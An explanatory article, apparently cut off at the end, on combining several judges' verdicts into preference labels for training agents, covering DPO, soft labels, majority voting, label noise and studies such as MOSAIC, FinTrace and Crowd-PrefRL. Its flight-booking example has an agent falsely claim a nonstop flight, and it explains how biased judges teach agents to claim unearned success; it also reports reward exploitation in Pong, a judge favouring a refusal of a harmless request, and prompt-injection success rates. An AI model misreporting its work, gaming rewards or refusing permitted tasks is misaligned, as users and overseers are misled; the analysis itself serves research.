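# Combining several judges to label preferences between agent trajectories

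## How comparisons between trajectories become training labels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by rewarding good behaviour. This works when someone can write the reward as a formula, as in a game with a score, but it works badly for tasks like folding laundry or arranging someone's travel, where people can recognise a good attempt more easily than they can define one. So researchers often have a judge, either a person or an AI model, pick the better of two attempts, and they use many such picks to train the agent. Judges make mistakes and disagree, which is a reason to ask several of them, but someone then has to choose a rule for combining their verdicts.

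In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver, and the developer runs the agent twice. In run A, the agent searches four times, compares the fares and books a nonstop flight for $240. In run B, it books a $190 flight that stops in Chicago and tells the user that the flight is nonstop. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, its calls to the airline's search tool and the results. Three judges, called a *panel*, read both trajectories. Two prefer A, while the third misses the stopover and prefers B because its flight is cheaper. *Aggregation* combines the three verdicts into one *preference label*, here "A is better", which goes into the training data.

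Robotics work usually compares *segments*, which are short stretches of a trajectory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video segments from simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

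A label comparing two runs is of little use for judging a third. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, therefore learns from many labels to score behaviour, including behaviour that no judge has seen. The agent then trains to raise the score this model gives it.

### From a verdict to a reward

The reward model gives each step of a trajectory a number. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of those numbers over run A. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two sums into a probability:

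$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that a judge prefers A to B. The probability of this depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

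Let $\mu$ be the share of the label that goes to A, so that $\mu = 1$ means "A is better" and $\mu = 0$ means "B is better". The reward model trains on the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs:

$$L = -\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1 - \mu) \log P(B \succ A)$$

If the model gives A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when the label is B. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is $P(A \succ B) - \mu$, so training on each pair pushes the difference up or down until the model's probability equals the label $\mu$.

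Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal for language models, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model (normally the same model before preference training). That goal has a known optimal solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

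$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the two probabilities close. The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can then replace the rewards in the cross-entropy loss with the log ratios and train the language model directly on the pairs. The label enters the loss in the same place, so what follows about hard, soft and wrong labels also applies to DPO.

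The derivation assumes one answer to one prompt, but an agent's run has many turns. The leftover term then depends on the state the agent has reached, and two runs soon reach different states. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the constraint that keeps the model near its reference, and also corrects for runs of unequal length. A more common adjustment is to compute the loss only on what the agent wrote, leaving out the environment's output, such as an airline's list of fares. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) and *FinTrace* (2026), which trains agents to use financial tools, both do this. Neither change identifies which of the agent's steps were good. As *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out, one label for a whole run gives every action the same supervision, so a pointless fourth search in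 run A gets as much credit as the correct booking.

### Hard labels, soft labels and ties

The panel in the flight example split two to one. A *hard label* records only the winner, while a *soft label* records the split as a probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels by counting the votes for each side, with a tie counting as half a vote for each. Most of its voters are human annotators, but in one dataset they are ten reward models. When a panel splits, a developer could also label the pair a tie or discard it.

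| Record of the 2–1 verdict | Loss on the pair | Reward difference that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label for A | $-\log P(A \succ B)$ | None: a larger difference always lowers the loss |
| Soft label of 2/3 for A | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log P(B \succ A)$ | 0.69 |
| Tie | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A)$ | 0 |
| Dropped pair | No term | No effect |

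Training on a hard label keeps widening the gap between the two trajectories' rewards unless other pairs or some limit on the network restrain it. When two of three judges prefer A, training on a soft label stops widening the gap once the model gives A a two-thirds chance of being preferred. Entering the three votes as separate comparisons gives exactly three times the soft-label loss, so the soft label loses only the number of votes, because two out of three gives the same label as six out of nine.

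Soft labels do not always give better results than hard labels, and in one test the way the loss used them mattered far more than whether they were used at all. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared several versions of DPO on single text answers (not agent runs) after flipping some of the labels, and measured how often each trained model beat Google's PaLM 2-L. With 10% of labels flipped, the model trained with ordinary DPO on hard labels won 83.0% of the time. Putting soft labels into the ordinary cross-entropy loss lowered the win rate to 73.4%. The paper's own method, which gives a pair less weight as its soft label approaches one half, reached 84.3%. The three methods ranked in the same order with 30% of labels flipped.

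There is a similar disagreement about ties. Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as $\mu = 1/2$ and dropped a pair only if the rater could not compare the clips at all. They remark that ties are informative for the reward model as long as they are not too common, which makes sense because a tie implies that the reward difference is near zero. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested this with simulated teachers that label robot segments from a known reward. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, agents did better when the teacher could declare ties, or skip pairs in which neither segment was any good, than when it always picked the segment with the higher reward. But *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) found that leaving out the "equal" labels from an AI judge that looks at images improved the trained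 robots. The likely explanation is that the simulated teacher declared a tie when the rewards were close, while the AI judge may have done so whenever it could not tell which segment was better.

### Majority vote and the Condorcet jury theorem

Suppose run A is better and each judge has a 70% chance of choosing it, independently of the others. All three judges are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. A majority of three is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five judges reach 83.7%, seven reach 87.4% and nine reach about 90%. Going from one judge to three adds more than eight points, while going from seven to nine adds fewer than three.

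The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785, concerns the accuracy of a majority vote. Its modern statement, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's accuracy increases with the number of judges and approaches 100%.

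An accuracy of 70% is realistic for people. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which human raters of agent behaviour erred on 12% to 37% of comparisons. Giving every rater an equal vote ignores these differences in reliability, so the paper's method estimates each rater's reliability and weights the votes accordingly.

Majority voting relies on the assumption that judges are usually right. When they aren't, adding judges makes the result worse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. Judges who are good overall can still be this bad on a particular kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of trials in which seemingly honest witnesses lie. Run B is similar because its last message claims a nonstop flight, and a panel that relies on last messages will get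 it wrong however many judges it has.

Judges are also less independent than they seem. Even if they never communicate, they read the same evidence, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. Language models trained on similar text have even more in common, so nine of them may provide far less information than nine independent judges would.

Voting also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose that 70% of all users would prefer A because they dislike stopovers, and the other 30% would sincerely prefer the cheaper flight. If each label came from one randomly chosen user, 70% of labels would favour A, and the reward model would learn a reward difference of 0.85. If each label were the majority vote of a panel of nine, 90% would favour A, and the model would learn a difference of 2.2. That would be an improvement if the minority had misread the run, but here their preference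 is sincere, and voting turns a moderate overall preference into a strong one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) accordingly recommends soft labels most where the right answer is subjective and depends on the annotator's experience.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The simplest kind of bad label is a random flip. Let $p$ be the true probability that A gets the preference, and let each label be reversed with probability $e$. A label for A can then arise in two ways, from a preference for A without a flip or from a preference for B with one, so its probability is

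$$p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = e + (1 - 2e)p$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that DPO's best-fitting model learns exactly this probability instead of $p$. With a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, a 90% preference for run A shrinks to 74%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that the best-fitting reward difference is the log-odds of the probability the labels show. That difference shrinks proportionally more, from 2.20 to 1.05, and at this flip rate it can never exceed 1.39, however good run A is. Run A still comes out ahead, because random flips only weaken preferences as long as $e$ is below one half, without reversing any of them.

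Christiano and colleagues corrected for rater error in their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The model can then treat some surprising labels as errors without shrinking the difference between the trajectories' predicted rewards.

When Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of an otherwise perfect teacher's labels on robot segments, the two training methods they tested often did poorly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels used to train reward models for single text answers. The average score gap between the better and worse answers halved with 16% of the labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% swapped, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watches only accuracy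 would probably miss the damage.

More data helps against random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of which differed from the noiseless answer. It found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though the fit was a little looser. The paper's explanation is that averaging out noise takes more comparisons. This somewhat weakens the case for panels of judges. If random errors were the only problem, a developer could collect one vote each on more pairs instead of combining several votes per pair, at least where new trajectories are easy to generate.

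Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than simple ones, so a single flip rate for all pairs is a simplification. The effect of errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu corrupted the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the reward models kept most of their signal. Corrupting the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed that signal and, for the small model, reversed about as many preferences as flipping half of all labels at random.

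*Systematic* errors go in the same direction each time. Suppose every judge accepts the agent's closing message as true. The judges will then repeatedly prefer runs like B, which claim a success they did not achieve, over runs that honestly report a problem. The loss does not distinguish these labels from correct ones, so the reward model learns to score claims of success higher, and the agent learns to make them. More labels from the same judges make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference, and a majority vote among those judges does not correct it.

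### Measuring the quality of labels

The obvious measure is *accuracy*, the share of labels that match a gold label. In a simulator, the gold label comes from a known reward. For a flight booking, it might come from a person who checks the ticket against the request.

*Precision* is useful when the judge passes or fails a single run instead of comparing two. If a judge passes 50 bookings and 40 of them are correct, its precision is 80%, no matter how many correct bookings it failed. Precision is often the measure to track when a developer trains only on the runs that pass.

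Without gold labels, one can at least check how well two judges agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two judges who toss coins agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. On balanced pairs, where each judge picks the left-hand run half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 85% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.35/0.5 = 0.70. If two judges each pass 90% of runs in a pass/fail task, $p_e$ rises to 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

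Another check, which needs only one judge, is to show it each pair of runs in both orders and measure how often it picks the same run. This rate is the judge's *consistency*, and it is zero for a judge that always favours the run shown first. The check does not detect a bias towards longer runs, because a judge that always picks the longer run is perfectly consistent. Because judges can be swayed by order, *ArenaRL* (2026), a method that trains agents on tournaments between their own trajectories, runs every comparison in both orders and combines the scores.

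Agreement between judges has the same weakness. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous on 37% of pairs, and they are right on 93% of those. Three copies of one such judge are unanimous on every pair, with a kappa of 1, but are still right only 70% of the time. Similarly, two judges with 85% accuracy on balanced pairs agree on 74.5% of pairs if their errors are independent, which gives a kappa of 0.49. If a developer measured a kappa of 0.70 between them instead, each judge would still be 85% accurate, but they would make more of the same mistakes, with both wrong on 7.5% of pairs rather than 2.3%.

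### Judging the pair or scoring each run

So far each judge has looked at both runs and picked one. A judge can also score each run alone, say from 0 to 9, and the run with the higher score is then preferred. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the usual terms, *pairwise* for picking and *pointwise* for scoring. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many runs, since ten runs need ten scores but contain 45 pairs.

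Scoring also seems to be less accurate than direct comparison, at least with AI judges. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gave two language models, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, descriptions of a simulated craft trying to land, and checked their judgments against the reward the craft went on to earn. Direct comparison was more accurate than scoring for both models, and the gap was larger for Flash. Flash did worse when scoring because it gave many descriptions the same score. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so about half of the pairs built from its scores were ties. When it ranked the descriptions in a group instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

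The same experiment shows that scoring judges against gold labels can count reasonable verdicts as errors. Both models ranked every pair correctly when one craft had crashed and the other had not. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they matched the reward in only 62% to 66% of cases. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to a mismatch between the goal as the judges read it and the hand-written reward.

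When a panel of judges gives scores, the way they are combined can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose that two of the judges in the flight example stay near the middle of the scale and each give run A a 7 and run B a 6. The third uses the whole scale and gives A a 3 and B a 9. Run A wins the vote two to one and has the higher median score, 7 to 6, but run B has the higher average, 7.0 to 5.7.

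## Training on labels from people or from a single AI judge

A panel of three judges must give three times as many verdicts as a single judge. The extra verdicts are worth collecting only if they produce better labels or better agents than asking one person per pair or a single AI model. Researchers have trained agents successfully on both kinds of single-judge labels, but those labels contained errors, and a panel would fix only some of them.

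### One human verdict per pair

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that people without any expertise could train deep-learning agents by comparing pairs of short clips. Most of the judges were contractors who knew neither the simulated environments nor the training method, and who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each of the eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of the seven Atari games. Several contractors could label clips from the same training run, but each pair got only one label, and the researchers trained the reward model as if one person had given all the labels.

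To measure the effect of human error, the researchers replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward, and measured every agent by the true reward it earned. On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human labels were as efficient as the program's on some tasks, but on others people had to answer about twice as many comparisons for the same result. With a robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful to the agent.

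On most Atari games, human labels gave similar or slightly worse results than the same number of the program's perfect labels. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 of the program's, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that raters made mistakes, that contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with one another, or that they worked at an uneven pace and so labelled too many clips from one stage of training. A panel could reduce the mistakes and the inconsistency, but it would not fix the uneven pace.

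It also wouldn't help much when the evidence is poor. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's own score, which an agent exploring at random rarely increases.

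Small differences between the results for human labels and those for the program's labels may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each human-label experiment only once. The results for the program's labels are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robots.

Labelling was cheap by the standards of the time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari agent cost about $25. Three verdicts per pair would have cost more than $100, enough to label three times as many pairs once each. More pairs helped on the robot tasks. With 1,400 of the program's labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

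### Reusing a crowd's labels

Christiano and colleagues found that they needed to collect labels throughout training. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it had missed. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

This makes human labels hard to share, since each new agent gets into situations that earlier raters never saw. Offline reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem by training agents on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, so several research groups can use the same labels. Yifu Yuan and colleagues built *Uni-RLHF* (2024) because the field lacked common tools and benchmarks for this kind of work. It combines an annotation platform for several types of human feedback, large crowdsourced sets of labels,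 and standard offline training methods.

Reusing those labels was difficult. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) studies *active querying*, which means choosing the next pair to ask about so that the answer gives the reward model as much information as possible. In a crude earlier version, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

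Zhou and Biyik used a more careful rule. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models and draws $M$ of them. Let $p_m$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to "A is better", and let $H$ be the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a two-way answer is. The expected information from asking about a pair is then

$$\text{gain} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

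Suppose half the models give run A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the answer should provide about 0.71 bits of information about which model is right. If every model gives A 50%, the answer provides none, because both outcomes are equally likely whichever model is right.

This rule worked fairly well with simulated labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong. Zhou and Biyik tested five methods of representing the reward model's uncertainty on twelve tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each reward model learned from only 68 labels. Active querying clearly beat random querying for three of the five methods. Its advantage was small enough to be chance for the paper's own method, and it had no advantage for the fifth.

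With the crowd's labels from *Uni-RLHF*, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and active querying did not beat random querying for any of them. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences, which methods designed for a single annotator have trouble capturing. This would also explain why active querying stopped helping, because the formula above assumes that one reward function lies behind all the answers. If raters want different things, an answer depends partly on who was asked, and the reward model learns less from it than the formula predicts.

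But the study did not test this explanation, and ordinary mistakes could produce the same result. Most of the human error rates that Chhan and colleagues cite are higher than the error rate of the simulated labels, and 68 labels are too few for errors to average out much.

Which explanation is right matters for panels because a majority vote removes many careless mistakes but also overrules raters who sincerely disagree. A developer could find out by showing the same pairs to several people, and to the same person twice. Raters who contradict themselves are probably making mistakes, while raters who are each consistent but disagree with one another probably want different things.

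It is also unclear how much the poor fit affects the agent. Zhou and Biyik did not report results for agents trained on the crowd's labels. In their tests with simulated labels, methods that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences produced agents of about the same quality.

### One AI judge comparing four runs

An AI judge can give verdicts on demand during training, without the wait for contractors. A developer can then use extra verdicts to compare each run with several others, instead of asking several judges about the same pair. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* to train tool-using agents that refuse harmful requests and carry out harmless ones. Their method, MOSAIC, lets an agent write out a safety check before each action and gives it a tool for refusing.

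During training, the agent attempts each task four times. GPT-4o reads the full trajectories, including the agent's reasoning, and compares every pair of them once, which takes six verdicts. Its instructions are short. An agent should refuse a harmful task immediately, it should not refuse a harmless one, and in borderline cases the judge should prefer helpfulness. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a run's reward is the sum of its three results:

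$$R(t_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(t_i, t_j)$$

The sums go directly into GRPO, without a reward model. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that strengthens the behaviour in runs whose rewards are above their group's average and weakens the behaviour in the others. Two smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns.

Agarwal and colleagues show one such group. The user asked for a summary of recent research on sound frequencies used in therapy, and the agent had tools to access a file containing a research paper.

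| Run | vs. 1 | vs. 2 | vs. 3 | vs. 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses the request | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2. Answers in general terms without using tools | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3. Lists frequency ranges without using tools | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4. Finds the file, reads it and summarises it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 |

The verdicts are not entirely consistent, since run 4 beats run 1 and run 1 beats run 2, yet runs 2 and 4 tie. Adding up the results still gives a clear ranking, with the best run first. But the refusal comes second, which goes against the judge's instructions because the request was harmless. Summing doesn't correct this kind of error, because the judge overrated the refusal in two comparisons and the sum counts both.

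The ranking also depends heavily on single verdicts. If the judge had reversed its verdict on runs 1 and 4, the refusal would have risen to 3.0 and the best run would have fallen to 1.5. A panel of three judges would make such reversals rarer, but it would need eighteen verdicts per group instead of six.

Some of the judge's errors come from presentation order. In one training run, GPT-4o preferred the trajectory it saw first in about 60% of comparisons. MOSAIC shows each pair in a random order, so this bias favours no trajectory on average, but it adds noise to the rewards. Judging both orders, as *ArenaRL* does, would remove much of the noise but would take twelve verdicts.

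A more basic limit is that these rewards don't measure how good the runs are overall. Each comparison adds exactly one point, so the four rewards always average 1.5, whether the runs are all excellent or all terrible. GRPO therefore reinforces the best of four bad runs just as it would the best of four good ones. The signal also weakens during training. The share of pairs that the judge called ties rose from about half to about three quarters over the first 50 steps, and a group in which every pair ties provides no information about which run was better.

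### Does comparing runs beat grading them?

Agarwal and colleagues also trained an agent with a pointwise judge, which read one trajectory at a time and labeled it appropriate or inappropriate. They had two reasons to expect worse results. A pointwise judge must apply one absolute standard across very different tasks. And when all four runs get the same grade, that part of the reward gives GRPO no training signal, even if some runs are much better than others.

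The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *Prompt injection* is an attack that plants instructions for the agent in the user's message (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

| Measure | Untrained | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge, main run | Pairwise judge, six repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03–0.15 |
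| Refusal of harmful tasks | 74% | 79% | 87% | 75–94% |
| Success of direct injection | 55% | 51% | 42% | 29–56% |
| Success of indirect injection | 40% | 44% | 33% | 25–43% |
| Score on harmless tasks it attempted | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |

The main pairwise run beat the pointwise run on every measure shown. The last column shows how much the results varied when the researchers repeated the same pairwise training. The single pointwise run was worse than the worst repeat on only two of the five measures, and only slightly, with 44% against 43% for indirect injection and 0.54 against 0.56 on harmless tasks. Even if the two judges were equally good, the pointwise run would come last of the eight runs on any given measure one time in eight. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for pairwise judging. It also doesn't show how a pointwise judge with a finer scale would have done,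 since this one could give only two grades.

The choice of judge seems to have mattered about as little. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, nearly all the results fell within the range of the six GPT-4o repeats. The exception was the score on harmless tasks, which did not improve on the untrained model's 0.51. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on one judge, but two judges can also produce similar agents by making the same mistakes.

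Training moves the agent towards the judge's standard, whichever model is the judge, and this does not always make the agent safer. MOSAIC reduced Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but the success rate of direct injection attacks rose from 19% to 28%, and the agent refused fewer harmful tasks. A judge instructed to prefer helpfulness in borderline cases would probably push a cautious model in this direction.

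### One AI judge and a reference run

Judging a pair of runs is easier when one of them is probably good. *FinTrace* applies this idea to agents that answer financial questions using data tools. For each question, one of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced a reference run. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters to imitate some of these references (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The fine-tuned models then attempted other questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt with the reference for that question.

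The judge received the two runs in random order and compared them on correctness, tool use, completeness and coherence. It could pick either run or rate them equal. The researchers kept a pair for DPO only if the reference beat the trained model's attempt.

There is some evidence that AI judges are good at comparing such runs. For the benchmark that accompanies the training data, an AI judge chose the best of three candidate runs for each question. On a sample of 100 questions, Cohen's kappa between its choices and those of financial experts was 0.89. Comparing a leading model's run with one from a much smaller model is probably even easier.

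The effect of DPO on the agents depended on their size:

| Model | Training | Answer quality (1 to 5) | Runs without a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | SFT | 2.52 | 10.2% |
| 8 billion | SFT, then DPO | 2.35 | 16.3% |
| 32 billion | None | 2.00 | 32.1% |
| 32 billion | SFT | 1.93 | 43.9% |
| 32 billion | SFT, then DPO | 2.71 | 5.8% |

The larger model improved a great deal, while the smaller one got slightly worse. *FinTrace* attributes this difference to model capacity. After DPO, the smaller model made more tool calls per question (7.0, up from 5.8), often chose the wrong tools, and filled its context window with unhelpful data before reaching an answer. The larger model chose its tools more accurately and had more room to improve, because after SFT it failed to finish 44% of its runs.

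Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the benchmark's main judge, so a model trained on its verdicts might score well partly because it learned that judge's preferences. Those preferences can't explain the fall in unfinished runs, but the fall suggests that much of the improvement came from pairs in which only one run reached an answer. Almost any judge could label those pairs correctly, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a single AI judge handles close cases.

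### What the reference filter can hide

Keeping only the pairs where the judge prefers the reference removes some errors. Suppose the reference is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the judge is right 85% of the time and never calls a tie. The judge then prefers the reference correctly in 68 pairs and wrongly in 3, so 96% of the 71 remaining pairs are labeled correctly. Without a judge, assuming that the reference is always better would be right 80% of the time.

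This advantage shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent's runs and the references are each better in half the pairs, only 85% of the labels left by the same judge are correct. If the agent's runs are better in 80 of 100 pairs, only 59% are correct. The filter then also discards most of the evidence that the agent now outperforms the references.

A biased judge is harder to notice. Suppose it always prefers the more polished run, and the references are always more polished. It will keep all 100 pairs, including 20 with the wrong label, and the references will appear to be excellent. A developer could get some warning from the number of discarded pairs, since a judge that never prefers the agent's run may be biased, but *FinTrace* does not report that number. Some of the references may well have been worse than the agent's runs. Financial experts reviewed the 800 reference runs in the benchmark,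 and the language model revised the faulty ones, but the training references came from the other questions, which did not go through that review.

Another problem is that the winner always comes from the same source. Any habit that distinguishes the leading models from the small one, such as a certain phrasing or layout, predicts the label perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with quality. DPO can make that habit more likely along with good tool use. Pairs in which the agent's own run won would have counteracted this, but the filter removes them.

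### A judge with better tools

Several of these problems arise because judges have no way to check what they are judging. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, ran a small test that shows how much the right tool might help. They asked language models to label pairs of trajectories from Darkroom, a game where an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a point for each step it spends on the goal square. The prompt explained the scoring and gave the goal's position. When both trajectories reached the goal, the judge only had to count how often the goal square appeared in each list of positions.

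Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. Given the same prompt, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly, according to the game's true reward. Dong and colleagues print a sample response in which a few lines of Python count 68 visits to the goal in one trajectory and 71 in the other.

A perfect score on 100 pairs is strong evidence of high accuracy, since a judge less than 97% accurate would get one less than 5% of the time. But the test changed the model and the tool together, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would have done without code, or whether the smaller models would have done as well with it. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to counting, which a program does exactly, so the tool probably explains much of the difference.

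A majority vote among the four Qwen models might not have fixed the miscounting. It would help if the models miscounted on different pairs, but counts as close as 68 and 71 in lists of a hundred positions are likely to be hard for all four. Using one judge that can run code is simpler and addresses the cause of the error.

Darkroom is an unusually favourable case, because a short program without a language model could label every pair that reaches the goal. Most agent tasks are only partly checkable. In the flight example, a judge that can look up the flight will find the stop in Chicago, but no program can decide how much a stopover should count against a lower fare.

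## Crowd-PrefRL: estimating which raters to trust without an answer key

To weight votes by reliability, a developer needs to know how reliable each rater is. Researchers mostly ask for preferences on tasks where nobody has the answers, so they usually can't test raters against an answer key. Crowd-PrefRL (Chhan et al.) instead estimates reliability from how often raters agree with each other, because two raters who are usually right will agree more often than two who guess.

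### Accuracy from agreement

Write a vote for run A as +1 and a vote for run B as −1. Suppose A is the better run in half of the pairs, which a developer can arrange by choosing at random which run to call A. Rater 1 is right with probability $p_1$ and rater 2 with probability $p_2$, and they make their errors independently. The product of their two votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected product is

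$$E[f_1 f_2] = \big[p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big] - \big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big] = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The quantity $2p - 1$ measures a rater's skill. It is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Take three raters with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, and therefore skills of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The developer doesn't know these numbers and sees only how often the raters agree:

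| Raters | Pairs on which they agree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

Each product contains two unknown skills, and three products are enough to find all three. Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other raters:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

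Rater 1's skill is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%, and the other two follow by division.

The square root could also be −0.8. If every rater were wrong as often as they are now right, all the products would stay the same. The developer can't rule this out from agreement alone, so they have to assume that most raters do better than chance.

The calculation also needs many pairs. With $S$ pairs, the standard error of an average product is roughly $1/\sqrt{S}$. With 100 pairs that is 0.1, which is larger than the 0.08 in the last row, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 2,500 pairs. Crowd-PrefRL collects only 100 or 200 pairs in each feedback session. Larger crowds help because 15 raters form 105 pairs of raters, and much of the noise averages out across them.

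### The Spectral Meta-Learner

With more than three raters, there are more products than unknown skills, and in real data no set of skills will match all the products exactly. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to use all the products at once. It combines the outputs of classifiers, programs that answer yes-or-no questions, but the mathematics is the same for votes on pairs of runs.

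Put the average products into a table with one row and one column per rater. For balanced votes this is the covariance matrix. Write $a_i = 2p_i - 1$ for the skill of rater $i$. Every entry off the diagonal is $a_i a_j$, and if the diagonal entries were $a_i^2$, multiplying the matrix by the list of skills would give

$$\sum_j (a_i a_j)\, a_j = a_i \sum_j a_j^2$$

This is the same list again, scaled by one number. A list with that property is an *eigenvector*, and here it is the lead eigenvector, the one with the largest scaling factor. The Spectral Meta-Learner computes the lead eigenvector $v$ from the data and uses its entries as voting weights:

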